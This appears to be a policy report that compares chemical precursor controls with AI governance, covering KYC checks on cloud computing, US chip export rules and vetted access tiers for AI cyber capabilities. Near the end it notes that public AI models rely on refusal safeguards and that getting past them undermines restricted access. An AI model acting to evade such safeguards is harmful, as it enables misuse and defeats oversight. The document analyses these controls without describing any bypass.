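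The marketplace does not have to check each buyer itself, so the main check still depends on many small sellers. But it can see patterns that no single seller can, such as one account buying from several shops. Cloud companies that offer other developers' AI models are in a similar position, because they hold the account and payment details and can see a customer's use of several developers' models.

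### Britain's licences

In Great Britain, the Poisons Act 1972 requires private buyers to hold a licence for nitric acid above 3 per cent and sulfuric acid above 15 per cent. The Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors* explains that people need the licence and a linked photographic identity document to import, acquire, possess or use the chemicals. Sellers must report suspicious transactions with both businesses and private customers.

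Under older Home Office guidance, applicants had to show why they needed the chemicals and declare every conviction, including old ones they would not normally have to disclose, though not all offences would count against them. The Home Office keeps licence data for 25 years, partly to check whether an applicant has held a licence before, and may share it with foreign governments when assessing someone's suitability. Licensing access to AI would probably create similar files on many more people.

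Northern Ireland still applies the EU regulation, so a licence from the Home Office is not valid there. A hobbyist who moves from Liverpool to Belfast needs a new one.

After an attack in Liverpool in 2021, the Home Office consulted on better reporting and on extra duties for online marketplaces. New regulations took effect in October 2023, and the guidance for sellers now explains that professional customers must show photographic identification.

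The Home Office does not appear to publish how many licences it has issued or how many suspicious-activity reports it receives. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often it refuses an applicant or whether the reports lead to investigations. EU governments must send the European Commission such figures every year, including the most common reasons for refusing a licence, but the regulation does not require anyone to publish them.

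### Whether the European rules work

The official evidence is thin and mostly concerns the first EU law. According to a European Parliament summary, the law reduced the amount of explosives precursors on the market without significantly disrupting suppliers, and governments received more reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. The reduction is encouraging because it suggests that most private buyers could manage without the chemicals. The increase in reports is ambiguous, since it could mean that sellers became more alert or that more people tried to buy chemicals for bombs. In an earlier report, the European Commission said it was too soon to draw conclusions from the data on licences and reports.

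The Commission lists five attacks between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used home-made explosives, two in England and the others in Paris, Brussels and Lyon. All five came after the first law began to apply in 2014, though most member states did not comply with it until the start of 2017. The EU concluded in the preamble to its 2019 regulation that the earlier controls had not done enough to keep the chemicals from criminals, and this led to the tighter rules now in force. But five attacks are too few to show what either law achieved, and nobody can count the people who gave up because they could not buy what they needed.

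Attackers may also switch chemicals. The Commission's 2023 report quotes Europol, the EU's police agency, as finding that jihadist terrorists were using one kind of home-made explosive less and simpler kinds more. The restrictions may have worked on the first kind, people may have found a way round them, or both. In a 2025 consultation, described in its *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, the Commission asked how serious the threat from alternative precursors was and how to control them.

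The 2019 regulation required the European Commission to publish an evaluation by 2 February 2026. The Commission was still working on it in November 2025, and in its February 2026 counter-terrorism plan it said only that it "is reviewing" the regulation. In *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), part of its internal security strategy, the Commission promised to propose a revised law in 2026. Neither the evaluation nor the proposal appears to be public as of early December.

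The Commission seems to have already decided part of the answer. According to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation, the Commission said in a July 2024 notice that the revision would address "the shortcomings identified by the evaluation", more than a year before it finished that evaluation. In the same notice, it raised the possibility of covering other high-risk chemicals that could be used in attacks.

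### The American programme that lapsed

The United States has no federal equivalent of the European limits on what private individuals can buy. Its main chemical security programme instead regulated the sites that held chemicals. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, any site with more than a set quantity of a listed chemical had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. The list had about 300 chemicals, including concentrated nitric acid. CISA, an agency within the department, then decided which sites were high-risk and required them to have a security plan and vet prospective employees for links to terrorism. There were about 3,200 high-risk sites, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*.

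This programme protected against theft, which customer checks cannot prevent. Customer checks would leave the same gap in AI, because a thief who copies a model's trained parameters does not need an account. A licensing system for customers would also need rules on the developers' own security.

The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate before the summer break, according to Axios (2023). CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* says that the agency can no longer require sites to report their chemicals, carry out their security plans or accept inspections. The agency offers voluntary advice through a service called ChemLock.

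The programme does not appear to have been revived since. The trade publisher 3E reported that supporters tried to restore it through the annual defence bill. According to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026), the administration treated the programme as over in its 2026 budget proposal, which would cut $40.0 million and 178 full-time posts. The same budget passage mentions delays to a separate rule that Congress ordered in 2007 on ammonium nitrate sales.

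The programme ended although almost everyone who voted wanted to keep it, and nobody had concluded that it was useless. An expiry date is meant to make legislators review a programme and drop it if it no longer helps, which studies of methamphetamine controls suggest somebody should do. An AI licensing law with an expiry date could end the same way this programme did. Researchers could have assessed the programme's value by comparing thefts before and after it lapsed in July 2023, but much of the information they would need is missing because sites no longer had to tell CISA what they held after the lapse.

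## Why the Chemical Weapons Convention does not list the acids

Drug and explosives laws work from lists, so most of their controls don't apply to an unlisted chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons based on the intended use of a chemical, so the ban can cover the acids even though they are on none of the treaty's three schedules.

### A ban based on purpose

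Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone, and peaceful activities such as industry, farming and medicine. The types and quantities of a chemical must also fit the stated purpose.

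The treaty text published by the OPCW defines a precursor more broadly than chemists do, as any reactant that takes part "at any stage" in making a toxic chemical. An acid can therefore count as a precursor even if none of it ends up in the finished substance.

A government might own two identical tanks of sulfuric acid, one at a fertilizer factory and the other at a plant where it intends to make nerve agents. The acid in the second tank is legally a chemical weapon even before anyone makes anything with it.

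The quantity of acid a government holds matters only as evidence of its intended use. A government that says its acid is for cleaning steel, but holds far more than its steelworks could use, would need to explain the excess. Colombian officials make a similar comparison when they set a company's quota. But the treaty gives no figure for acid, and nobody routinely checks the stocks.

The criterion also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. A new poison is illegal from the day someone makes it as a weapon, whereas most drug controls don't cover a designer precursor until a government lists it. An AI law could copy this by banning the use of any model for certain purposes. A developer could not then avoid the ban by building a model that fell just outside a technical definition.

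Banning the use of chemicals as weapons does little to identify the people who intend to use them that way. The treaty requires every member country to outlaw chemical weapons at home. But Anthony (2014), in *Exports of Dual-Use Chemicals to Syria*, a paper for a European network of think tanks, points out that the treaty does not tell governments in detail how to comply.

### What the schedules do

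Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look. An early negotiating text published by the Conference on Disarmament described the listed precursors simply as those "identified for monitoring". Anthony quotes the treaty expert Graham Pearson, who wrote that the schedules "were never intended to be, and never could be, comprehensive".

The Convention's schedules are long because many entries cover whole families of chemicals. An OPCW database of scheduled chemicals had more than 29,000 entries when Anthony wrote, and the families could in theory contain millions, most of which nobody has made. The treaty listed chemicals by family some three decades before the European Commission proposed doing so for designer precursors.

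The thresholds rise with the amount of ordinary industrial use a chemical has. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as nerve agents. A country may have no more than one tonne of them in total, and only laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt from declaring them. Schedule 2 chemicals have small-scale uses. For example, thiodiglycol is a solvent in inks but can also be used to make mustard gas, according to Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. Schedule 3 chemicals have large industrial markets. Plastics makers use phosgene, a weapon in the First World War, and triethanolamine is an ingredient in shampoo, according to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*.

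| Chemicals | A site must declare them above | Inspectors can visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Almost any amount | Any declared amount |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |
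| Sulfuric, hydrochloric and nitric acid | No duty to declare | No routine inspection |

The figures for the inspection thresholds come from NACWC, India's authority for the treaty, which notes that they are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. NACWC's *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3* shows a smaller factor for Schedule 3.

Unlike the other rows, the row for other organic chemicals covers products that are on no schedule. Inspectors take an interest in these factories because their versatile equipment could be switched to making more dangerous chemicals. Most American declarations under the treaty fall into this group, and the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, requires only a production range and details of the site. This is the part of the treaty most like a threshold on computing power, since it applies to what a site could make. An AI regulator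 who wanted a register of large developers could ask for about as little information.

### Where the acids fall

The duties on makers of unlisted organic chemicals do not apply to acid factories either, because the acids contain no carbon. This also exempts sulfuric acid from the lower threshold for organic chemicals that contain sulfur. A site that makes 201 tonnes of acetone a year has to declare it, but a site that makes a million tonnes of sulfuric acid does not.

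The OPCW does not seem to have published a reason for leaving out these acids. The size of the trade cannot be the whole explanation, since industry makes many millions of tonnes of phosgene a year and phosgene is on Schedule 3. The criteria for listing probably explain more. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have been used as weapons or are precursors to weapons. Anthony describes the listed precursors as "immediate" ones, meaning close to the finished weapon. Acids are general-purpose reagents, and a government could list hundreds of others on the same grounds.

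Applying the criteria also requires judgement. The guidelines for the schedules (OPCW, 2019) list factors that governments must take "into account" when they consider adding a chemical, but do not state that meeting one is enough. Chlorine was used as a weapon in the First World War but is on no schedule, presumably because so many industries use it. The general purpose criterion still covers it.

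The treaty was also meant to protect trade. Member countries promise to carry it out without hampering economic development, and not to keep restrictions on peaceful chemical trade that conflict with its obligations. Requiring declarations from every acid plant would have been hard to reconcile with those promises.

Listing the acids would also have given inspectors very little useful information. Going by the EPA's figures, an average American sulfuric acid plant makes roughly 260,000 tonnes a year, so it would pass the 200-tonne inspection threshold about seven hours into the year. A 1 per cent error in its accounts would amount to 2,600 tonnes. Inspectors comparing production with sales could not tell a diverted truckload from a metering error.

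Leaving the acids off the schedules also frees their sellers from the treaty's trade rules. Under those rules, before a Schedule 3 chemical goes to a country outside the treaty, the exporting government should obtain a statement that the buyer will use it only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on. The statement also gives the quantity, the end use, and the end user's name and address.

### Export lists and catch-all controls

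Governments use export laws to control chemicals that worry them but that the Convention does not list. In the 1980s, Iraq bought most of the chemicals for its weapons on the open market, supposedly for civilian use. The Australia Group, an informal forum of exporting countries formed in 1985, tries to prevent a repeat. It had 41 member countries when Anthony wrote. Membership is voluntary, and members use the Group's common lists as a starting point for their own controls, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

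The Australia Group's list of precursors, *Export Control List* (2025), includes about 25 industrial chemicals that are not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, such as potassium fluoride, but it leaves out all three acids. Members also tell one another when they refuse a licence, so that a buyer refused by one country cannot simply try the next.

Catch-all controls apply to unlisted goods. In the European Union, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted product once the authorities have warned the exporter that it may be meant for a chemical weapon. An exporter who already knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. A seller of hydrochloric acid can therefore export for years without paperwork under these rules, and then need a licence to supply one customer.

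Catch-all controls turn the general purpose criterion into a duty for sellers. They place almost no burden on honest traders, but they depend on someone knowing about the intended weapons use. A seller who asks no questions will rarely learn of it, and an intelligence agency may have a suspicion too vague to justify stopping a sale. Export controls on computing have the same problem.

### What happened with glycol

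Monoethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, was not on any control list in 2003, when a Dutch company shipped some to Syria's Ministry of Industry. That August the United States warned Dutch officials that Syria could use it to make rocket fuel. The shipment had already left the Netherlands, but Belgian customs officers stopped it.

The authorities could not hold the glycol shipment for long. Dutch officials had no power over goods leaving Belgium. Belgian officials could not act because the glycol was not on any control list, and they could not impose a catch-all control on a Dutch exporter. A later analysis concluded that the evidence would have been too weak to refuse a licence anyway, because the stated use was plausible and nothing tied the buyer to a weapons programme.

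In 2006 the Dutch security services reported confidentially that glycol could also be used to make mustard gas. Licensing officials thought the report lacked the concrete evidence they needed to refuse a sale. Between 2008 and 2010 the chemical distributor Brenntag exported about 70 more tonnes of glycol to Syria.

The Netherlands raised glycol with the Australia Group in 2008, but the members did not add it to the common list. Their main reasons were that a licence requirement would have seriously affected the commercial market and that governments could already use a catch-all control if they had information about a particular risk.

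This is probably the closest thing on record to an official explanation of why the acids are on no such list, since both reasons apply to them at least as well. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because by 2008 the Dutch government had received two warnings about glycol and Syria, and neither had led to a refusal. Officials could in principle have used the catch-all control, but they wanted more proof than the warnings contained.

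Listing a chemical did not guarantee a better decision. Since 1998, Germany had granted 98 licences for exports to Syria of chemicals on the EU's control list. The stated uses included coating metal, etching glass and adding fluoride to drinking water. German officials judged these uses plausible after consulting intelligence reports and checking whether partner countries had refused similar sales.

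In January 2012 Britain licensed two exports of fluoride to Syria for finishing aluminium parts of showers and window frames. It revoked the licences that July, before any delivery. Critics later noticed that an earlier report on Iraq's weapons had named one of the Syrian buyers as a front company. The minister responsible could not say for certain whether his officials had considered this. An AI company that vets customers could likewise approve someone whose name is already in another organisation's files.

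Anthony found no evidence that any of these exports contributed to Syria's chemical weapons, but he thought diversion could not be ruled out. He wrote in January 2014, only months after Syria admitted having such weapons, so his finding is not strong proof that the chemicals went where the buyers said.

### The Syria list

In June 2012 the EU banned exports to Syria of the chemicals on its ordinary control list. In 2013 it stopped relying on catch-all controls for the country. *Council Regulation (EU) No 697/2013*, adopted on 22 July 2013, required prior authorisation to export 38 more chemicals to Syria, all of them everyday or fairly common. The chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, came a month later.

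The list includes acetone, ammonia, chlorine, ethanol, methanol, sulfur and glycol. Most entries apply only at a concentration of 90 per cent or more. Goods packed for retail sale are exempt, apart from isopropanol (rubbing alcohol). European companies could still sell nearly all of these chemicals elsewhere in the world without a licence under weapons rules.

The list includes hydrogen chloride, but the 90 per cent limit means that the entry covers the gas and not ordinary hydrochloric acid, which is mostly water. Sulfuric and nitric acid are not listed. The list does include sulfur and sulfur trioxide, which industry uses to make sulfuric acid, so an exporter needed permission to send Syria those raw materials but not the acid itself.

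A list for one country burdens trade much less than a general one. Anthony expected that checking unlisted chemicals bound for a few sensitive destinations would have little effect on European companies, because those sales are few and small. German exports of hydrogen fluoride to Syria over 14 years were worth about 0.75 per cent of the German industry's sales of that chemical in a single year. Anthony preferred country-specific lists to catch-all controls, which usually have no effect without specific intelligence about a shipment. Canada goes further and requires a licence for all exports to certain countries.

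Lists like these work less well when buyers hide who they are. The Australia Group warned in 2012 that Syria was using front companies in other countries to obtain goods. The EU rule covers goods sold elsewhere for use in Syria, but an exporter has to recognise the front company to apply it. An AI company could similarly keep a general-purpose model open to nearly everyone and require approval for users in a few places. It would have to establish where each user really was without the help of customs checks.

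The Syria list stayed in force after the government it targeted, that of Bashar al-Assad, fell in December 2024. The EU lifted its economic sanctions but kept the measures it considered necessary for security. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1098* (2025) deleted 25 articles and eight annexes of the main Syria regulation, but kept the article requiring prior authorisation and the annex listing the chemicals. A Dutch order a month later, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 26 juni 2025* (2025), kept it an offence to export the listed goods without permission.

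The Council of the European Union renewed the remaining measures on 18 May 2026, and they now run until 1 June 2027 (The Brussels Times, *10 non-EU countries align with newly extended sanctions on Syria*, 2026). Its draft decision cited more than 100 suspected chemical weapons sites still in Syria (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision amending Decision 2013/255/CFSP concerning restrictive measures*, 2026). Inspectors have since returned. In September, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014.

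The underlying decision has an expiry date, as did the American programme for chemical sites, which has lapsed. EU governments have renewed the decision on time and dropped the parts they no longer wanted.

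## Customer checks for cloud computing used to train AI

Under the EU's Syria list, buyers in one country face extra scrutiny. American officials have tried something similar with the computing power used to train AI models. Computing has a better chokepoint than acid, but officials and lawmakers have spent years disagreeing about which customers to check.

### Why computing looks like a chokepoint

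Training a model means running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that the computing used for training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, much faster than chips had become cheaper. Most developers cannot afford a large enough data centre, so they rent chips from cloud companies.

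Only a few companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, can rent out enough chips to train a leading model. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 large data centres worldwide, which is more than the number of American sulfuric acid plants. But American technology companies own most of these data centres, so regulating a few owners would cover a large share of the market.

A cloud company rents out its chips, so it can cut a customer off at any moment. An acid supplier cannot take back a drum it has sold, and a government cannot control what happens to a chip once it has left the country. Cloud companies also bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much each customer uses.

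### Egan and Heim's proposal

Microsoft had already called for customer checks on advanced AI computing, but Egan and Heim's paper was the first to work out the idea in much detail. Egan was at the Harvard Kennedy School and Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

Under the proposal, checks would apply to customers who buy more than a set total number of calculations. The suggested starting threshold was about the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the threshold would have covered only a handful of models. The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry, because it might need to fall as methods become more efficient or rise as defences against misuse improve.

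Suppose a start-up wants to rent several thousand chips for a few months. Under the proposal, the cloud company would go through these steps:

1. It collects the start-up's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors.
2. It identifies everyone who controls the start-up or owns at least 25 per cent of it, and checks the details against government registers.
3. It asks in general terms what the computing is for.
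4. It monitors total use, with warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold in case a smaller customer grows into it.
5. It reports the start-up to the government if it fits a "high-risk" profile, and keeps a record whether it grants or refuses access.

Signs of a high-risk customer include strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing than today's leading models need. The last is equivalent to the "extraordinary quantity" that American acid exporters must report, but it is easier to apply because a cloud company can look up roughly how much computing the largest models took to train.

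Egan and Heim took most of this from banking, where the law requires banks to identify customers and their owners, check risky ones more closely and report suspicious activity. They also drew warnings from banking's problems. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers also began splitting cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

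A buyer of computing could likewise split a project among several accounts or cloud companies. Egan and Heim expected cloud companies to spot one customer posing as several, but catching a customer who splits a project between competitors would require those companies to share information, which antitrust law may restrict. Acid sellers also can't see what a customer buys from other sellers, except under the EU's licences for private buyers.

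The proposal is weakest at establishing what customers use the computing for. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data, and some sell services that make it technically impossible to do so. They cannot always tell whether a customer is training a new model or running an existing one for millions of users, since both take a lot of computing. Egan and Heim thought the type of chips and the way the customer wants them connected would give a reasonable indication of which it is. The total amount of computing a customer uses can also mislead, because developers run many trials and may use two to four times as much computing as the final training run.

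Compliance was expected to be cheap because so few customers would be affected. By comparison, American financial firms, which have to check nearly everyone with a bank account, spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022.

### The rule Commerce proposed in 2024

The US government's first attempt was broader. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of 19 January 2021 concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move to new ones. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 added the training of AI models.

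The rule would have applied to anyone in the United States who rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software, including through free trials. Companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP address, and verify the identities of foreign customers. Americans would have had to provide the same information so that companies could tell who was foreign. The department left out national identity numbers after hearing that checking them would be too burdensome.

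The identity check had no threshold. This makes sense for hacking, since an attacker may need only one cheap server. DEA likewise set a zero threshold for hydrogen chloride gas because illegal laboratories bought small cylinders. But the identity check would have burdened a very large number of ordinary customers, which Egan and Heim's threshold was meant to avoid.

The rule would also have required American companies to make their foreign resellers check their own customers. DEA took a similar step in 1996 for American solvents that importers were reselling in Colombia.

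For AI, a company would have had to report any deal in which a foreign customer could train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, naming the customer and disclosing the training run. The department would have decided later which technical features made a model reportable. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 calculations, roughly five times the common estimates for training GPT-4. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in its summary, *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose.

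The government could have restricted or banned the accounts of a person it found to be repeatedly misusing American servers, or of customers from a country where it found many doing so. A cloud company could also have applied for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it followed good security practices to deter abuse. The department would then have judged the company's conduct, which is easier to inspect than the intentions of thousands of customers.

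### Objections to the checks

Many of the objections date from 2021, when the department consulted on the first order and received 21 comments. Most commenters expected substantial costs. Cloud companies typically asked customers for little more than an email address and a way to pay, so verifying them would have been a new task.

Some doubted the checks would work, because skilled attackers could get past identity verification. Others warned that threatening to ban foreign accounts would send customers to foreign cloud companies. The acid trade partly supports this warning, since foreign buyers could always turn to a seller outside the United States.

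Some commenters asked the department to make sure companies could comply with the rule without breaking European or Californian data protection law. Others wanted more disclosure, because European privacy law had made it harder for American police to find out who owns a website. The department replied that the data it wanted was either not protected or fell under an exemption. The department also had to consider negotiations with other countries over the flow of personal data, which some commenters did not want the rule to disrupt.

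The department weakened the rule with one concession, agreeing that foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would not count as American providers. A customer renting from such a subsidiary might never have faced the check.

### What became of the proposal

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training. The revocation did not cover his own 2021 order on foreign hackers, so the Commerce Department could have gone ahead with the identity checks alone. It does not appear to have issued a final rule on either the checks or the reports.

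The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This suggests that the reports in the 2024 proposal have not become compulsory, since compulsory reports would leave Congress with less need for a voluntary channel.

Since then, American policy has concentrated on export controls, aimed mainly at China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it treated renting access to them differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, decided in 2009 that supplying computing over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert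 from the law firm Wiley.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes BIS guidance confirming that anyone sending advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence. But no American rule stopped the same subsidiary from renting identical chips from a Malaysian data centre.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear power over this kind of access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026), and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. As of mid-November, the Senate had not passed it. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

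### From yearly limits to the November 2026 rule

The closest parallel to the acid thresholds was in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with an exception for small orders. The exception let a buyer receive chips with a combined "total processing performance" of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. This score is based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. The limit equaled about 1,700 Nvidia H100s, a popular AI chip from 2022.

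The rule set a cumulative threshold, much like the monthly limit of 50 gallons of acid per foreign buyer. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so it was never really tested.

A narrower chip export rule followed in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Before shipping, a seller applying for a licence had to list the buyer's remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer also had to have strict KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised users.

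The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule aimed directly at renting computing power, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

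BIS requires a licence to move the chips, not to rent them out, so it can act without the power that the Remote Access Security Act would provide. The requirement still applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100 chips. The rule adds together the performance of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot treat linked sites as separate sellers.

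The 2026 threshold limits how much computing a data centre supplies at one time, while Biden's figure of 10^26 calculations concerned the total used for one model. Running at full speed, 760 H100s would take about four years to reach that total. The new rule therefore covers much smaller projects than the reports in the 2024 proposal probably would have, but only for customers from certain countries.

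The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are going to an American company and the sender meets certain reporting requirements. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Like DEA's list of 14 destinations for acid, this list is short and will need updating if the trade moves to other countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to it.

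| | Egan and Heim | Commerce proposal, 2024 | Commerce rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the seller checks | Any customer above the threshold | All foreign customers | Customers with possible owners in China or other embargoed countries |
| Threshold | Total computing used to train a model like GPT-4 | None for identity checks; large models for training reports | About 760 H100 chips supplied at one time |
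| What the government receives | Reports of high-risk customers | Reports of foreign training runs | Licence applications |
| Outcome | Not adopted | Apparently never made final | In force |

### A large order of computing and a tanker of acid

The size of a purchase is a much better guide to which customers to check in computing than in acid sales. An American fertilizer company can buy acid by the trainload without raising suspicion. Egan and Heim's threshold would have covered a handful of AI training projects in 2023, few enough for an official to read a file on each.

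They also expected a wide gap between most customers, who would use far less than the threshold, and the few training leading models, who would use far more. If so, the exact position of the threshold would not matter much, and few honest customers would fall just above it. Acid sales have no such gap, because orders come in every size from a bottle to a trainload.

A large computing order is hard to place anonymously because the customer wants thousands of chips in one connected cluster, usually has to reserve them in advance, and negotiates a contract with a sales team.

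The DEA exempted the largest deliveries of hydrogen chloride gas, whereas computing rules apply to the largest orders. Both approaches can be right, because an illegal drug laboratory needs little gas, while training a powerful new model takes a great deal of computing.

A cloud company can also use its own billing records to monitor customers after the sale, whereas Colombia has to require acid buyers to keep logs.

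An order for cloud computing reveals less about the buyer's intentions than an order for acid does. An official can infer from it that a company is probably training a large model, but a model that writes software can also help an attacker find flaws in other programs. The 2026 rule focuses on who owns the customer, which is easier to establish than the customer's purpose, although owners can hide behind shell companies.

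The rule does depend on purpose in its exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS exempted these systems because it does not see the same threat in them. Somebody has to confirm that a Chinese customer is running a recommender system on the chips, so Egan and Heim's doubts about whether cloud companies can see what their customers are doing apply to this exemption.

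### What the threshold misses

The most obvious omission from these checks is the use of finished models. Someone who wants a model's help with an attack can pay for an account or download an open-weight model, and using either takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed for training. Egan and Heim left this use out deliberately. Developers run a separate system of checks on the users of finished models.

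Some dangerous models also fall below the threshold because they are small. Egan and Heim acknowledged that specialised models requiring little computing had already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Lowering the threshold to cover these models would bring in so many harmless projects that the reports would be of little use. As training comes to need less computing, more capable models will fall below any fixed threshold.

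The largest technology companies train models in their own data centres, so customer checks on rented computing would miss some of the most powerful models. Egan and Heim suggested that these companies might monitor and record their own computing use. The companies could then use those records to file something like the yearly production reports that acid manufacturers send to DEA.

The rules have also left out most American customers. The 2024 proposal would not have required checks on Americans, and the 2026 rule covers an American company only if its parent is based in one of the listed countries. This is reasonable for a policy about foreign rivals, but it does nothing about a domestic customer with bad intentions, just as American drug rules require no check on domestic buyers of liquid acid.

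The November rule also seems not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, because those chips were never exported. The Remote Access Security Act would cover them. It would be strange if this gap lasted long, since the American government has more power over data centres at home than over those in Malaysia.

Customer checks abroad depend on the honesty of the data centre operator. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. It also sells computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. A customer check by a company under such suspicion gives little assurance, whatever the threshold. As with dishonest chemical suppliers, finding the operators who divert chips may achieve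 more than asking every data centre for more paperwork.

American rules reach foreign data centres only because their operators want American technology. A Chinese company that rents out Chinese-made chips inside China has no reason to send the American government a list of its customers. If such chips become good and plentiful enough, American controls will no longer reach the developers whom the November rule was written to stop.

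## Vetted access to AI models with dangerous capabilities

Checks on rented computing don't cover people who use finished models, so the companies that run the strongest models have started checking their own users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now reserve some cybersecurity and biology capabilities for people and organisations they have vetted.

*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) recommended a similar approach. It singled out as particularly promising know-your-customer (KYC) checks and "structured access", in which users get different permissions according to their role. A company that runs a model on its own computers can trace misuse to a particular user and cut that user off.

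### What any user gets

Anyone can ask a general Claude model to review code, fix known flaws or sort through security alerts, but the model is likely to refuse requests that go much further. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its general models as conservative and says they block "most cyber work", because the skill that helps a security team find and fix a flaw also helps a criminal exploit it.

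A developer can offer the same model in public and restricted versions with different safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, and its restricted Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. When software flags a request to Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, Anthropic can block it and pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic says this happens in under 5 per cent of sessions.

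The EU's explosives law works in a similar way, since anyone can buy weak nitric acid and only the strong product needs a check. But weak acid stays weak after the sale, whereas the public version of an AI model is limited only by its safeguards. If someone gets past those safeguards, vetting the users of the restricted version achieves little.

### Getting more help with cybersecurity

Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's programme for security professionals has had three tiers. OpenAI's equivalent, called Daybreak, has two.

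| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test their security | Organisations |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | The same for critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review involving the US government |
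| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Mostly defensive work | Organisations and adults |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing | Organisations |

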